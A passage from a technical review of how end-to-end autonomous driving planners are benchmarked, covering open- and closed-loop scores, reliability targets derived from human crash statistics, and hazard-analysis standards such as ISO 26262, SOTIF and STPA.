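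Li and colleagues left the car's past positions out of the model's inputs, since a human driver had produced them, and called the resulting model Ego-MLP. They also ran UniAD and VAD with and without data on the car's own motion, fed VAD blank images, and counted how often planned paths hit a kerb. They scored everything with the same program, which used 10-centimetre grid cells and accounted for the car's heading.

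| Planner | Images | Own motion | Distance | Collisions | Kerb hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | No | Yes | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | No | Yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD | Blank | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
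| VAD | Blank | No | 4.33 m | 7.63% | 3.81% |

With blank images, VAD detected nothing, yet its average distance rose by only nine centimetres. When Li and colleagues left the images intact but fed it half the car's true speed, the distance rose to 3.19 metres. VAD was therefore planning mostly from the car's speed. The last two rows show that it could use the images when it had to, but it relied on them little when the speed was available. There were already signs of this shortcut in Jiang and colleagues' own results.

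UniAD and VAD also use the car's motion in the component that builds the grid, so leaving it out of the planner alone isn't enough. Published results that looked camera-only had benefited from it. When Li and colleagues also removed it from that component, VAD's distance from the recorded path rose from 0.72 to 1.25 metres. In response to this finding, Sun and colleagues designed SparseDrive to estimate its own speed instead of receiving it, though an accurate estimate could still serve as the same shortcut.

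Hu and colleagues found UniAD's final adjustment helpful, but Sun and colleagues found it harmful. In Li and colleagues' test, it lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised kerb hits from 1.72% to 7.83%, because it moved paths away from other cars and off the road.

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* defends open-loop testing, arguing that the fault lies in the test data and the measures. Simple extrapolation works when most frames go straight, but turns still separate good planners from bad ones. UniAD's collision rate was 0.26% going straight, 0.55% on left turns and 0.73% on right turns. Open-loop tests are also fast and use real images, whereas simulators, as Li and colleagues accept, differ from the real world. Zhai and colleagues call AD-MLP "an impractical toy" and never proposed using it to drive.

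The defence is right about the data, and a test set full of turns would be an improvement, but it would not make other road users react or let a planner's errors build up. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that AD-MLP had a success rate of zero in Bench2Drive, where it had to drive for itself in a simulator.

### Tests that come closer to driving

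nuPlan adds a closed-loop test to large-scale data from real roads. It scores progress, comfort, time to collision and obedience to traffic rules as well as collisions. In its 2023 challenge, the planner that ranked first in the open-loop test did poorly in the closed-loop one, as Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, recount.

NAVSIM stays with recordings, and other road users still don't react, but it replaces the distance from the human path with a score for each four-second plan:

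score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC stands for causing no collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping enough time before a possible collision, C for comfort and EP for progress. A plan that hits the pedestrian scores zero, however smooth it is, while one that passes too close but is otherwise perfect still scores 7/12, or 58%. The second version of the test adds traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. It also does not penalize a plan for breaking a rule that the human driver broke in the same scene.

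Leading planners now score about the same on NAVSIM's ordinary scenes but can differ much more on harder ones. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists EponaV2 at 90.4 and SpanVLA at 90.3 on NAVSIM's first version. On navhard, a harder set of scenes, they score 52.0 and 40.1, a difference of about 12 points.

Bench2Drive tests a planner in the CARLA simulator, where other traffic responds to it. *BLUE* (2026) describes 220 routes with 44 types of scenario and 23 kinds of weather. Each route is about 150 metres long, according to *Judge, Then Drive* (2026), so the whole test covers about 33 kilometres. The success rate is the share of routes that the planner completes in time without a violation. The driving score is the percentage of each route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for every violation. *SafeDrive* (2026) lists factors of 0.50 for hitting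 a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting anything else and 0.70 for running a red light.

A car that finishes the route therefore scores 50 if it hits a pedestrian and 49 if it runs two red lights without hitting anyone. Over 220 routes, hitting one pedestrian lowers the average score by at most 0.23 points. Wang and colleagues note that the same planner's score can vary by about five points from run to run.

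| System | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP | 18.05 | 0.00% |
| VAD | 42.35 | 15.00% |
| SparseDrive | 44.54 | 16.71% |
| UniAD | 45.81 | 16.36% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 89.15 | 70.00% |
| TakeVLA | 89.72 | 73.73% |

*Don't Shake the Wheel* re-implemented SparseDrive and got a result level with UniAD's. SparseDrive's success rate of 16.71% isn't a whole number of routes out of 220, so it may average several runs or leave some routes out. Sun and colleagues reported the SparseDriveV2 figures themselves. TakeVLA has the highest driving score in the July 2026 survey, but the survey covers only planners with a second training stage, so others may have scored higher.

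Scores have doubled since SparseDrive, but better planners may not be the only reason. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* points out that many earlier planners learned from a weaker expert program than some recent planners did. The stronger expert itself scores 97.02. Planners also train in some of the simulated towns used in the test, so a good score is weak evidence of how they would drive on streets they have never seen.

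SparseDriveV2's 70% success rate means that it failed 66 routes, or one every half-kilometre. A failure may be a timeout, and the routes contain many difficult scenarios, so this isn't a crash rate. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that the efficiency score reported with these results expresses the car's speed as a percentage of nearby traffic's. Results tables count a higher score as better, even though SparseDrive's 170 would mean driving 70% faster than the cars around it.

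Fail2Drive, also in CARLA, tests planners on 100 rare and difficult routes and 100 standard ones for comparison. Guan and colleagues report that strong planners can perform much worse on the rare routes, a drop that an average driving score hides. An assessor can use the drop to tell whether a planner has learned to avoid obstacles in general or only those in its training data.

WOD-E2E, Waymo's long-tail dataset, returns to open-loop testing on real images from eight cameras but concentrates on rare situations. Human raters mark the paths they prefer, and the Rater Feedback Score measures how well a plan agrees with those preferences. If the raters prefer to wait behind the van, a planner that waits gets credit even though the recorded driver went past. Guan and colleagues caution that these preferences depend on the raters' instructions and on how the test frames each scene.

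### How well one score predicts another

Wang and colleagues compared published results across tests using rank correlation, which is 1 when planners rank in the same order on two tests and −1 when the order is reversed. If distance on open-loop recordings predicted driving score well, the correlation would be near −1, because lower distances and higher scores are better. For seven planners it was −0.36, which could easily be due to chance. UniAD had the smallest distance of the seven and the second-lowest driving score.

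NAVSIM's overall score correlated much better with Bench2Drive's driving score, at 0.90 across eight planners. Of its component scores, progress was the best predictor, at 0.83. Freedom from collisions had a correlation of only 0.45, partly because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it. Even a score of 98.5 means that the planner caused a collision in at least 1.5% of scenes.

The planner SafeDrive came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive, despite having the best collision result of all. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which loses points for driving too slowly. Yet the scoring rules they describe for this comparison don't count slow driving in the driving score. *SafeDrive* does list a penalty for it, so the planner's score may follow stricter rules than the others'. Counting slow driving lowers the score of another planner, Hydra-NeXt, from 73.86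 to 65.89.

Eight planners with different cameras, networks and training data are a small sample, and most of the driving scores come from single runs. Wang and colleagues also cite work at Waymo which found that closed-loop failures fall predictably as open-loop error falls within one family of networks, but not between families. A developer may therefore learn something from open-loop results when comparing versions of its own planner, but much less when comparing it with a rival's. All of these correlations use simulator scores, not crashes on real roads.

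### How to read a new planner's results

1. Identify the test, its version and the scoring rules. For nuScenes, find out how the paper averages over time and checks for collisions. For Bench2Drive, find out whether slow driving lowers the score.
2. List everything the planner receives, including the car's speed at any stage of the network. Then look for a planner without cameras in the same comparison. If it scores about as well, the result says little about whether the new planner responds to what is on the road.
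3. Turn percentages into counts. On nuScenes, a gap of 0.05 percentage points is two or three frames. On Bench2Drive, a lead of less than five points may disappear in the next run.
4. Separate collisions from progress and comfort, and collisions with people from the rest. If the paper gives only a combined score, ask for its parts.
5. Compare ordinary scenes with difficult ones, such as turns, navhard or Fail2Drive's rare routes. A large drop is a warning even when the average is high.
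6. Check that the system in the test is the one that will drive. Guan and colleagues want papers to report the sensors, route inputs, controller, safety filters, training data and random seeds, any of which can change the result.
7. Watch the failures. A success rate of 70% doesn't show whether 66 failed routes have 66 causes or one.

### What no benchmark can supply

To justify removing the supervisor, a developer needs to know the rate of harm on the roads where the car will operate. Calculating that rate requires a count of harmful events and the exposure, meaning the distance or time over which they occurred. Benchmarks count failures in selected scenes, and nobody knows how much ordinary driving each scene represents. If a planner fails in one out of ten scenes with a half-hidden pedestrian, the danger depends on whether the car meets such a scene once a month or fifty times a day. That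 frequency has to be measured on the roads where the car will operate.

These benchmarks also leave out most of the driver's other duties. Each test drive has a fixed start and end, so the planner never has to judge whether conditions are suitable for it to drive, and the standard scores don't cover faults in the car. A planner with no fallback could get full marks on every test described here.

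## Setting the reliability target for driving without a supervisor

A reliability target is a limit on how often a driverless car may cause harm, per mile or per hour of driving. To set one, a developer needs to know how many crashes the supervisor has been preventing and how often human drivers crash. The best-known calculations use American statistics, which are in miles.

### How many crashes the supervisor prevents

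A simple formula gives the crash rate of a supervised car:

crash rate = e × p × (1 − s)

The expected number of crashes per mile is e × p × (1 − s), where e is the number of dangerous errors the stack makes per mile, p is the chance that an uncorrected error ends in a crash, and s is the share of errors the supervisor catches. Suppose a stack makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles, and one uncorrected error in ten ends in a crash. With a supervisor who catches 99.9% of the errors, the car crashes on average once every 10 million miles. Without a supervisor, s is zero and the car crashes once every 10,000 miles. Removing the supervisor multiplies the crash rate by 1/(1 − s), or 1,000 in this example.

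An average American vehicle is in a police-reported crash about once in 300,000 miles. On its supervised record, this stack looks 33 times safer than an average driver, but without a supervisor it is 30 times more dangerous. To match the average driver on its own, it could make only one dangerous error in about 30,000 miles. The ratio between its unsupervised and supervised crash rates depends heavily on the supervisor. It is 100 if the supervisor catches 99% of errors, and 10,000 if the supervisor catches 99.99%.

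The share of errors that supervisors catch, s, is hard to measure. Suppose a fleet logs 10,000 interventions and 10 crashes, which suggests that supervisors caught 99.9% of the errors. If only one uncorrected error in ten ends in a crash, supervisors missed about 100 errors, and s is 99%. If half of the interventions were unnecessary as well, s is 98%. For the same logs, these two assumptions reduce the estimated effect of removing the supervisor from a 1,000-fold increase in crashes to about a 50-fold increase.

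A developer can avoid estimating s by working out what each intervention prevented, which gives e × p more directly. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, describes developers analysing incidents after the test driver has taken control to assess whether the car would have crashed. The accuracy of the result depends on the simulation or judgement used in that assessment.

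### Where the formula fails

The formula treats the supervisor's reliability as fixed. The UN regulation on Level 2 driver assistance requires drivers to monitor the road at all times, but their attention varies and may depend on how reliable the stack is. A driver who has corrected nothing for 10,000 miles may be more likely to look at a phone than one who has to correct the car every ten miles. If the stack becomes ten times more reliable while the share of errors its drivers catch falls from 99.9% to 99%, the supervised crash rate stays the same. The crash record would then hide the improvement, and it could hide a deterioration in the same way.

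Interventions can also come too late. At 50 km/h, a driver who brakes half a second late travels another seven metres toward a pedestrian before braking. The car may still hit the pedestrian, but more slowly than it would have without the driver. A startled driver may also swerve into the next lane and cause a crash that the stack would have avoided. Neither case fits a formula in which the supervisor either catches an error or misses it.

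Errors also differ in how easy they are to catch. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 errors are slow drifts, of which supervisors catch 99.99%, and one is a sudden swerve, which they catch half the time. Supervisors then catch 99.94% of all errors, so the formula predicts about 1,700 times as many crashes without them. But if an uncorrected drift causes a crash one time in a hundred and an uncorrected swerve does so half the time, there would be only about 42 times as many. Most of the crashes under supervision come from swerves, and removing the supervisor only doubles those. A developer should therefore apply the formula to each kind of error separately and add up the results.

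Some crashes don't depend on the supervisor, such as being rear-ended at a red light. Including them makes the overall increase smaller. On the other hand, a supervised record contains few errors in the duties that the stack takes over only when the driver leaves.

### Level 3

A Level 3 user doesn't have to watch the road, so s is close to zero for any mistake the system doesn't detect, and the target is as strict as at Level 4.

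Handovers add a second source of crashes. The rate of these crashes is the rate of handover requests, times the chance that the person fails to take over properly, times the chance that a crash follows. Proposals from October 2026 that GlobalAutoRegs summarises would reduce the last factor by requiring the system to end the handover and bring the car to a minimal risk condition if the user is not suitably engaged when the time for the handover runs out. A Level 3 system with a good fallback of this kind therefore needs nearly the same capabilities as a Level 4 system, at least within its ODD.

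### How often human drivers crash

NHTSA, the US road safety agency, publishes the main figures in *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). In 2024, Americans drove 3.294 trillion miles. Crashes killed 39,254 people, or 1.19 per 100 million miles, and injured 74 per 100 million miles. The middle column below shows NHTSA's crash counts divided by the same mileage. The last column uses NHTSA's counts of the vehicles involved, as reproduced by the National Safety Council, an American safety charity.

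| Severity, 2024 | Crashes per 100 million miles | Vehicles in crashes per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 1.10 | 1.69 |
| Injury | 51 | 93 |
| All police-reported | 188 | 332 |

The two columns differ because a collision between two cars is one crash, but the last column counts each vehicle separately. A developer that counts every crash involving one of its cars should compare its total with that column. Compared with the middle column, a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would appear to crash nearly twice as often.

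Police reports also miss many minor crashes. The National Safety Council estimates that there were about 13.1 million crashes in 2024, compared with 6.18 million in police reports. A driverless fleet's sensors can record every minor crash, so a fair comparison has to leave out those that nobody would have reported to the police.

The human rate also changes over time. The death rate was 1.38 per 100 million miles in 2021, and NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) projects 1.10 for 2025. For the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) gives 0.99, although first quarters are usually lower than the rest of the year. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives a higher figure, 1.12, for the first half of the year. The two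 2026 figures aren't directly comparable, because the council also counts deaths on private roads and deaths up to 100 days after a crash, whereas NHTSA stops at 30 days.

The rate varies even more by place than by year. NHTSA's projected rates for 2025 range from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. A robotaxi that drives only in one city, at low speed and in good weather, needs a benchmark from human drivers on the same streets and in the same conditions, because the national average includes fast rural roads it will never use.

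### How many miles without an event

Suppose harmful events happen independently at a constant rate r per mile. The chance of driving N miles without one is then e^(−rN), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. To show with confidence C that a fleet's rate is below r, this chance has to be no more than 1 − C. Solving for N gives

N = −ln(1 − C) / r

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the required distance without a death is about three divided by the death rate. Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated a distance of 275 million miles. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover it. A fleet of 3,000 on the same schedule would take five months, but only if the software stayed the same throughout.

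Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 77 people injured per 100 million miles, which requires 3.9 million miles without an injury. Counting crashes is more consistent with the formula, which assumes independent events, because one crash can injure several people. At the 2024 rate of 51 injury crashes per 100 million miles, the required distance is 5.9 million miles. It is 3.2 million miles at the rate for vehicles involved in injury crashes, which better matches a fleet's own count.

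"95% confidence" means that a fleet exactly as dangerous as the benchmark would have only a 5% chance of completing the test without an event. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the fleet is safe enough. A fleet safer than the benchmark can still fail the test. Over 275 million miles, a fleet with half the human death rate has a 22% chance of causing no deaths, and one with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance. After one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and after two, to 578 million.

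### Why an improvement takes far more

A developer may want to show that its cars cause, for example, 20% fewer deaths than human drivers. Over 275 million miles, human drivers would cause about 3.0 deaths and the developer's cars about 2.4, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

The random variation in a count is roughly its square root, so it grows more slowly than the count itself. Over 5 billion miles, the expected deaths are 54 for human drivers and 43 for the fleet. The square root of 43 is about 6.6, and a one-sided test at 95% confidence requires a gap of 1.645 times that, or 11 deaths. The expected gap is just large enough. But the fleet's actual count would be higher than expected about half the time, so a fleet that really was 20% safer would have only an even chance of passing. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would have to drive 11 billion miles to raise that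 chance to 80%, or 215 billion if it were only 5% safer.

The same calculations with the 2024 crash rates give these distances:

| Type of crash | Miles without a crash, to show a rate no worse than human | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 272 million | 11.2 billion |
| Injury | 5.9 million | 243 million |
| All police-reported | 1.6 million | 66 million |

The distances in the last column are for an 80% chance of passing and are about 41 times those in the column before it. Kalra and Paddock acknowledge that even these distances are optimistic, because they are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly.

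### Ways to need fewer miles

The most common reply is to count events that happen more often. Police-reported crashes are 170 times as frequent as fatal ones, and near misses are more frequent still. In a European Commission paper of October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, researchers tested warning signs of crashes on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832.

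These results come from human driving, and a learned planner may have a different mix of crashes, so a developer can't assume that the ratio of 170 to 1 holds for its stack. A planner that often brakes for no reason might cause many minor rear-end crashes but few deaths. Another might almost never have a minor crash but occasionally fail to detect a pedestrian while driving at full speed. Many minor crashes can quickly show that a fleet is unsafe, but a low number is weaker evidence that deaths will be rare.

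Prior evidence can also reduce the test distance required. In the simplest Bayesian calculation, an assessor treats earlier tests and simulation as equivalent to some number of event-free miles. If that number is 200 million, only 75 million more are needed to reach RAND's 275 million. But the assessor has to justify the 200 million. Simulated miles count only to the extent that the simulator reproduces the errors the stack would make on the road, and miles driven by an earlier version of the network may not count in full.

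With a sequential test, the developer checks the results as they arrive and stops as soon as they are clear enough. The limits for stopping have to allow for the repeated checks, or a fleet that isn't safe enough will eventually pass after a lucky run. By the statistician Abraham Wald's approximations, a fleet that is 20% safer would need about 8 billion miles on average, a modest reduction from the 11 billion for the fixed test. The greater benefit may be that the developer can start with a few cars and stop early if they do badly.

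Kalra and Paddock recommended other kinds of testing, pilot schemes, and rules that change as evidence comes in, rather than delaying driverless cars until they had driven billions of miles. They warned that some uncertainty would remain even with these measures.

### Rival targets

The average driver is the easiest benchmark to calculate, but the average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at their phones. According to NHTSA, 30% of traffic deaths in 2024 happened in crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver. Excluding those deaths lowers the rate from 1.19 to 0.83 per 100 million miles. This only approximates the rate for sober drivers, because it still counts the impaired drivers' miles and leaves out the risk of being hit by a drunk driver, which a driverless car also faces. But the difference suggests how much worse than most sober people a car could drive while still matching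 the average.

The UN rules adopted in June 2026 require an automated driving system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Gardner (2026), a lawyer at Shoosmiths, notes that the system must also create no unreasonable risk for its occupants or other road users.

A developer can instead choose a fixed failure rate, which doesn't change with each year's crash statistics and which engineers can divide among the parts of a system. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and automated driving systems, expresses the rate as a mean time between failures, the average number of driving hours from one failure to the next. At 25 miles per hour, the average American vehicle goes about 12,000 hours between police-reported crashes, 43,000 between injury crashes and 2.4 million between fatal ones.

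Setting a target is difficult because a failure can mean either a dangerous error or a crash. If one dangerous error in ten ends in a crash, a stack that makes such an error every 1,200 hours crashes every 12,000 hours, as often as the average car. A target of 10,000 hours between dangerous errors would therefore be demanding, but the same target for crashes would be slightly worse than average. A stated time between failures means little without the definition of failure and an estimate of p, the fraction of dangerous errors that end in a crash.

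A fourth approach is to aim for the least total harm, including the harm from waiting. Kalra and Paddock point out that wrongly rejecting a safer system would prolong the risks of human driving. If driverless cars took over 1% of American driving and caused 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, they would prevent about 80 deaths a year at the 2024 rate. Preventing these deaths could justify an early release on less certain evidence, especially if the cars improve with use. Kalra and Paddock also mention a non-inferiority test, which a system passes if it is at most a small, agreed amount worse than human drivers.

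However, a lower rate per mile doesn't guarantee less total harm. If cheap robotaxis attract people who would have taken a train, total mileage rises and offsets some of the reduction in harm. The calculation also treats a death caused by the new system as equal to one it prevents, even though they usually happen to different people. For these reasons, total harm is more useful for deciding national policy than whether a particular stack is ready.

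### What "competent and careful" means

The phrase doesn't correspond to a published crash rate. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum that adopted the rules, is drafting guidance on how to apply it. The UK's proposal of May 2026 for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would have manufacturers explain how they define and apply the standard, taking national differences into account. It mentions two approaches, one based on a reference driver and the other on behaviour.

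In the reference-driver approach, the manufacturer compares its system with a human driver or a mathematical model of one. In the scene with the van, the pedestrian would step out at the same moment for both, and the system would have to do at least as well as the reference driver. In the behaviour-based approach, the manufacturer describes what a competent and careful driver does, such as passing the van slowly enough to stop if someone steps out, and shows that its system does the same.

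A later amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* clarifies that neither approach has priority and that manufacturers may combine them. It also calls for care in selecting and interpreting data on human drivers. The text is still a draft, which the forum could adopt in March 2027, according to the record of UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

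This flexibility makes sense because both approaches have gaps. A list of good behaviours may leave out the situation that matters, and a comparison with a reference driver depends on the quality of the driver model. UN Regulation 157, an older rule for automated lane keeping, contains two models of a competent and careful driver, which help to decide whether a human could have prevented a crash. If the modelled driver also crashes, the crash may count as unpreventable, so a weak system could pass because the model is weak.

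In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which another vehicle cut in front of a driver. The first model takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 to start braking, and brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. It reacted later than the human drivers in 27 cases, crashing in three of them, and didn't react at all in four more. The second model responds in proportion to the threat. It never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human drivers in 28 cases, which Olleja and colleagues considered overly careful.

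The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first model. All 38 events were near-crashes, so every human driver had avoided a collision, and the sample excluded drivers who were distracted or steered away. But the drivers were ordinary volunteers, and a model of a competent and careful driver should be able to avoid the same collisions. If the first model were the benchmark, a system could hit another car in three situations where real drivers didn't, and the crashes could still count as unpreventable.

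### What a good average can hide

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, objects to relying on averages at all. A fleet can have a good overall record and still drive negligently in some situations, or shift risk from one group of road users to another.

A target based only on crash rates would allow dangerous behaviour as long as the total number of crashes stayed low. For example, a fleet might have half the usual number of crashes but sometimes pass a stopped school bus at full speed because its training data contained few stopped school buses. A person who did that would be negligent, even with a clean record on the motorway. A behaviour-based reading of "competent and careful" can address this directly, because the manoeuvre is wrong whether or not a child was there.

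A fleet could reduce total deaths while shifting risk to pedestrians. Of every 100 people who died on American roads in 2024, 62 were inside a car, truck or bus, 18 were pedestrians and 20 were others outside, mostly motorcyclists. A fleet that halved the deaths inside vehicles, increased pedestrian deaths by half and left the rest unchanged would bring the total down from 100 to 78, which is 22% better than the average driver.

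A developer can guard against this by setting a separate limit for each group, but then needs more evidence. Pedestrian deaths in the US are about 0.21 per 100 million miles. Showing at 95% confidence that a fleet does no worse would take about 1.4 billion miles of driving without killing a pedestrian, five times RAND's distance for all deaths. Road mileage alone will therefore take longest to show whether a driverless car is safe enough for the people most exposed to its errors, so scenario tests with pedestrians have to supply much of the evidence before the supervisor leaves.

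## Finding hazards in a stack trained as one piece

Scenario tests only cover dangers that somebody has thought of, so engineers list those dangers systematically in a hazard analysis before testing. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as driving past a parked van too fast to stop for someone who steps out from behind it. In traditional methods, engineers look for parts that break, but a learned planner can create this hazard with every part working as designed.

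### Why fault trees and failure tables fit poorly

A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to its causes. Under "car hits pedestrian", an engineer might write "brakes fail" and "camera and radar both fail", then divide each branch until it reaches single components with known failure rates. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works forwards from the components, listing in a table the ways each one can fail and what would follow.

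Both methods need components that engineers can examine one at a time. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, argued that an end-to-end network has no such components in the usual sense. Engineers may find a group of neurons that seems to detect pedestrians, but that group formed during training, and retraining on slightly different data can change it arbitrarily. The objection is weaker for UniAD and SparseDrive, which have named parts, but those parts still pass learned features to each other, and the meaning of those features can shift with each retraining.

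Calculating probabilities in a fault tree also requires knowing which failures are independent. Suppose a detector and an occupancy forecast each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. But in UniAD both use the same grid. If half of the detector's misses come from a blurred grid that also causes the forecast to miss them, both miss about one pedestrian in 2,000, which is 500 times as often.

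Salay and colleagues were less worried about failure modes. They reasoned that a learned component fails as other software does, by giving a wrong output for some input, so the existing analysis still applies. It does, but the resulting FMEA table has only one row, "wrong path", and doesn't identify which streets or pedestrians will trigger it. A hazardous path may even be correct by the standard of the training data. If the recorded drivers passed parked vans at 50 km/h and nobody stepped out, a planner that does the same has learned its task correctly.

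### What the four ISO documents cover

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) divides the problem among four documents, and has marked all of them for revision.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a camera freezing as the car nears the van. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018) includes an analysis of failures that share a cause, but excludes "the nominal performance" of electronic systems. It therefore doesn't cover a case where a working camera and network miss the pedestrian. The draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10*, in ballot since 14 October 2026, keeps the exclusion.

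ISO 26262 also assumes a human driver. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C), and the combination determines a safety integrity level from A to D, or QM if ordinary quality management is enough. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) point out in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that controllability means the driver's ability to avoid harm by reacting in time, so the rating can't apply directly to Level 4 automation. An event with severe injuries (S2) in a common situation (E4) gets level B if drivers can normally control it (C2), but level C if they can't (C3). In a rare situation (E2), the same change in controllability raises the event from QM to level A.

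Shinde and colleagues would replace the driver's reaction with two measures: how reliably the car switches to its own fallback in time, and how well people nearby can anticipate its movements. A pedestrian who can't tell whether the car is slowing may step out at the wrong moment, even if no part of the car has failed.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF, 2022), addresses risk from an incomplete specification, inadequate performance or foreseeable misuse. This includes the risk of missing a pedestrian, but not faults, which it leaves to ISO 26262, or cyberattacks.

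A component can look harmless under ISO 26262 and still create a SOTIF hazard. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, analysed a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If its perception software wrongly judges a road suitable, drivers may let go where they need to steer. The ISO 26262 analysis rated this event QM because the driver remains responsible. The SOTIF analysis rated it S2 and C2, which under ISO 21448 calls for an assessment of the remaining risk. A developer who reuses such a component at Level 4 can't keep the QM rating, because it depended on the driver being responsible.

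ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI components and their data. It includes a model of how AI errors arise and a safety analysis for data sets, but leaves the hazard and risk analysis of the whole vehicle to the other documents. ISO says it also doesn't go into specific methods, such as deep neural networks.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), or ISO/TS 5083, covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems as a whole, from design to operation. It exempts systems already in development when it came out in April 2025. Chen describes it as the overarching document of the set, but warns that developers can't justify an end-to-end system by standards alone, because such systems lack validated standards.

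### Looking for unsafe commands instead of broken parts

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats safety as a control problem. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, then draw the system as controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. For each command, they look for four kinds of unsafe action, all of which can occur without a fault. At the van, the planner might not brake at all, brake hard with a lorry close behind, brake a second too late, or release the brake while the pedestrian is still in the lane.

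STPA usually treats an end-to-end network as a single controller and examines it only while it drives. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) breaks the network down into perception, navigation, and prediction and planning. It also extends the analysis to development, so a developer's decision, such as leaving tunnel entrances out of the training scenes, can count as an unsafe action.

Their case study is a Level 3 function for motorways. These are some of its findings:

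| Stage | Unsafe action | One cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Scenes omit weaving traffic where ramps join | Team overlooked regional differences in ramps | Scenario library covering several regions |
| Data preparation | Conflicting sensor data stays unresolved at speed | Poor rule for choosing which sensor to trust | Continuous estimate of each sensor's reliability |
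| Training | Network detects small debris poorly | Too few examples | Dedicated data set and labelling standard |
| Verification | Validator misses conflicts in dense traffic | Test library lacks such traffic | Library with coverage criteria |
| Deployment | Car leaves its ODD without alerting the driver | Monitor insensitive to sudden changes | "High-sensitivity" ODD monitoring |

Kou and colleagues list 14 representative unsafe actions, nine of them in the three stages before verification. They trace six of these actions to 20 causes and derive 17 requirements. They think an analysis of the driving phase alone would have missed most of the unsafe actions. That is plausible, but a good analyst who began with "car does not avoid debris" would also ask why, and could trace the problem to the training data. Kou and colleagues had no second team analyse the same function with the older method,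 and they ran no tests. The study therefore shows which causes an analyst can find with UniSTPA, but not which matter most.

The method also has limits for a Level 4 stack. It covers networks with recognisable modules, so less of it would apply to a planner such as SSR, which has no detection or mapping. Some entries, including the hazard that the car fails to hand over control safely, assume a driver. A Level 4 developer would have to rewrite them around the fallback.

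### Four characteristic failures

Errors can compound once the car leaves the states in its training data. Suppose a planner makes one bad plan in 1,000 in familiar states, and in the worst case every later plan is bad too, because the car is now somewhere unfamiliar. An open-loop test of 100 plans returns the car to the human's path each time and finds 0.1 bad plans on average. In a closed-loop test, where the car follows its own plans, the average is 4.9. Over 200 plans, the open-loop average doubles to 0.2, while the closed-loop average almost quadruples to 19. For an error rate ε and T plans, the closed-loop average is roughly εT²/2 as long as εT is small.

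AD-MLP scored well on recordings and failed completely in Bench2Drive, which fits this pattern. But it drove without cameras, so compounding errors may not be the only cause of its failure. A better experiment would start a simulated car half a metre too close to the van and record whether that error grows or shrinks over the next few seconds.

A planner may also rely on cues that merely accompany what human drivers do. The clearest experiment is Li and colleagues' blank-image test, in which VAD planned almost as well with blank camera images. When they instead kept the real images but set the car's speed input to 100 metres per second, VAD produced wildly impractical paths. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) discusses a related "inertia problem". Stationary cars in recordings mostly stay stationary, so a network can learn to treat being stopped as a reason to stay stopped.

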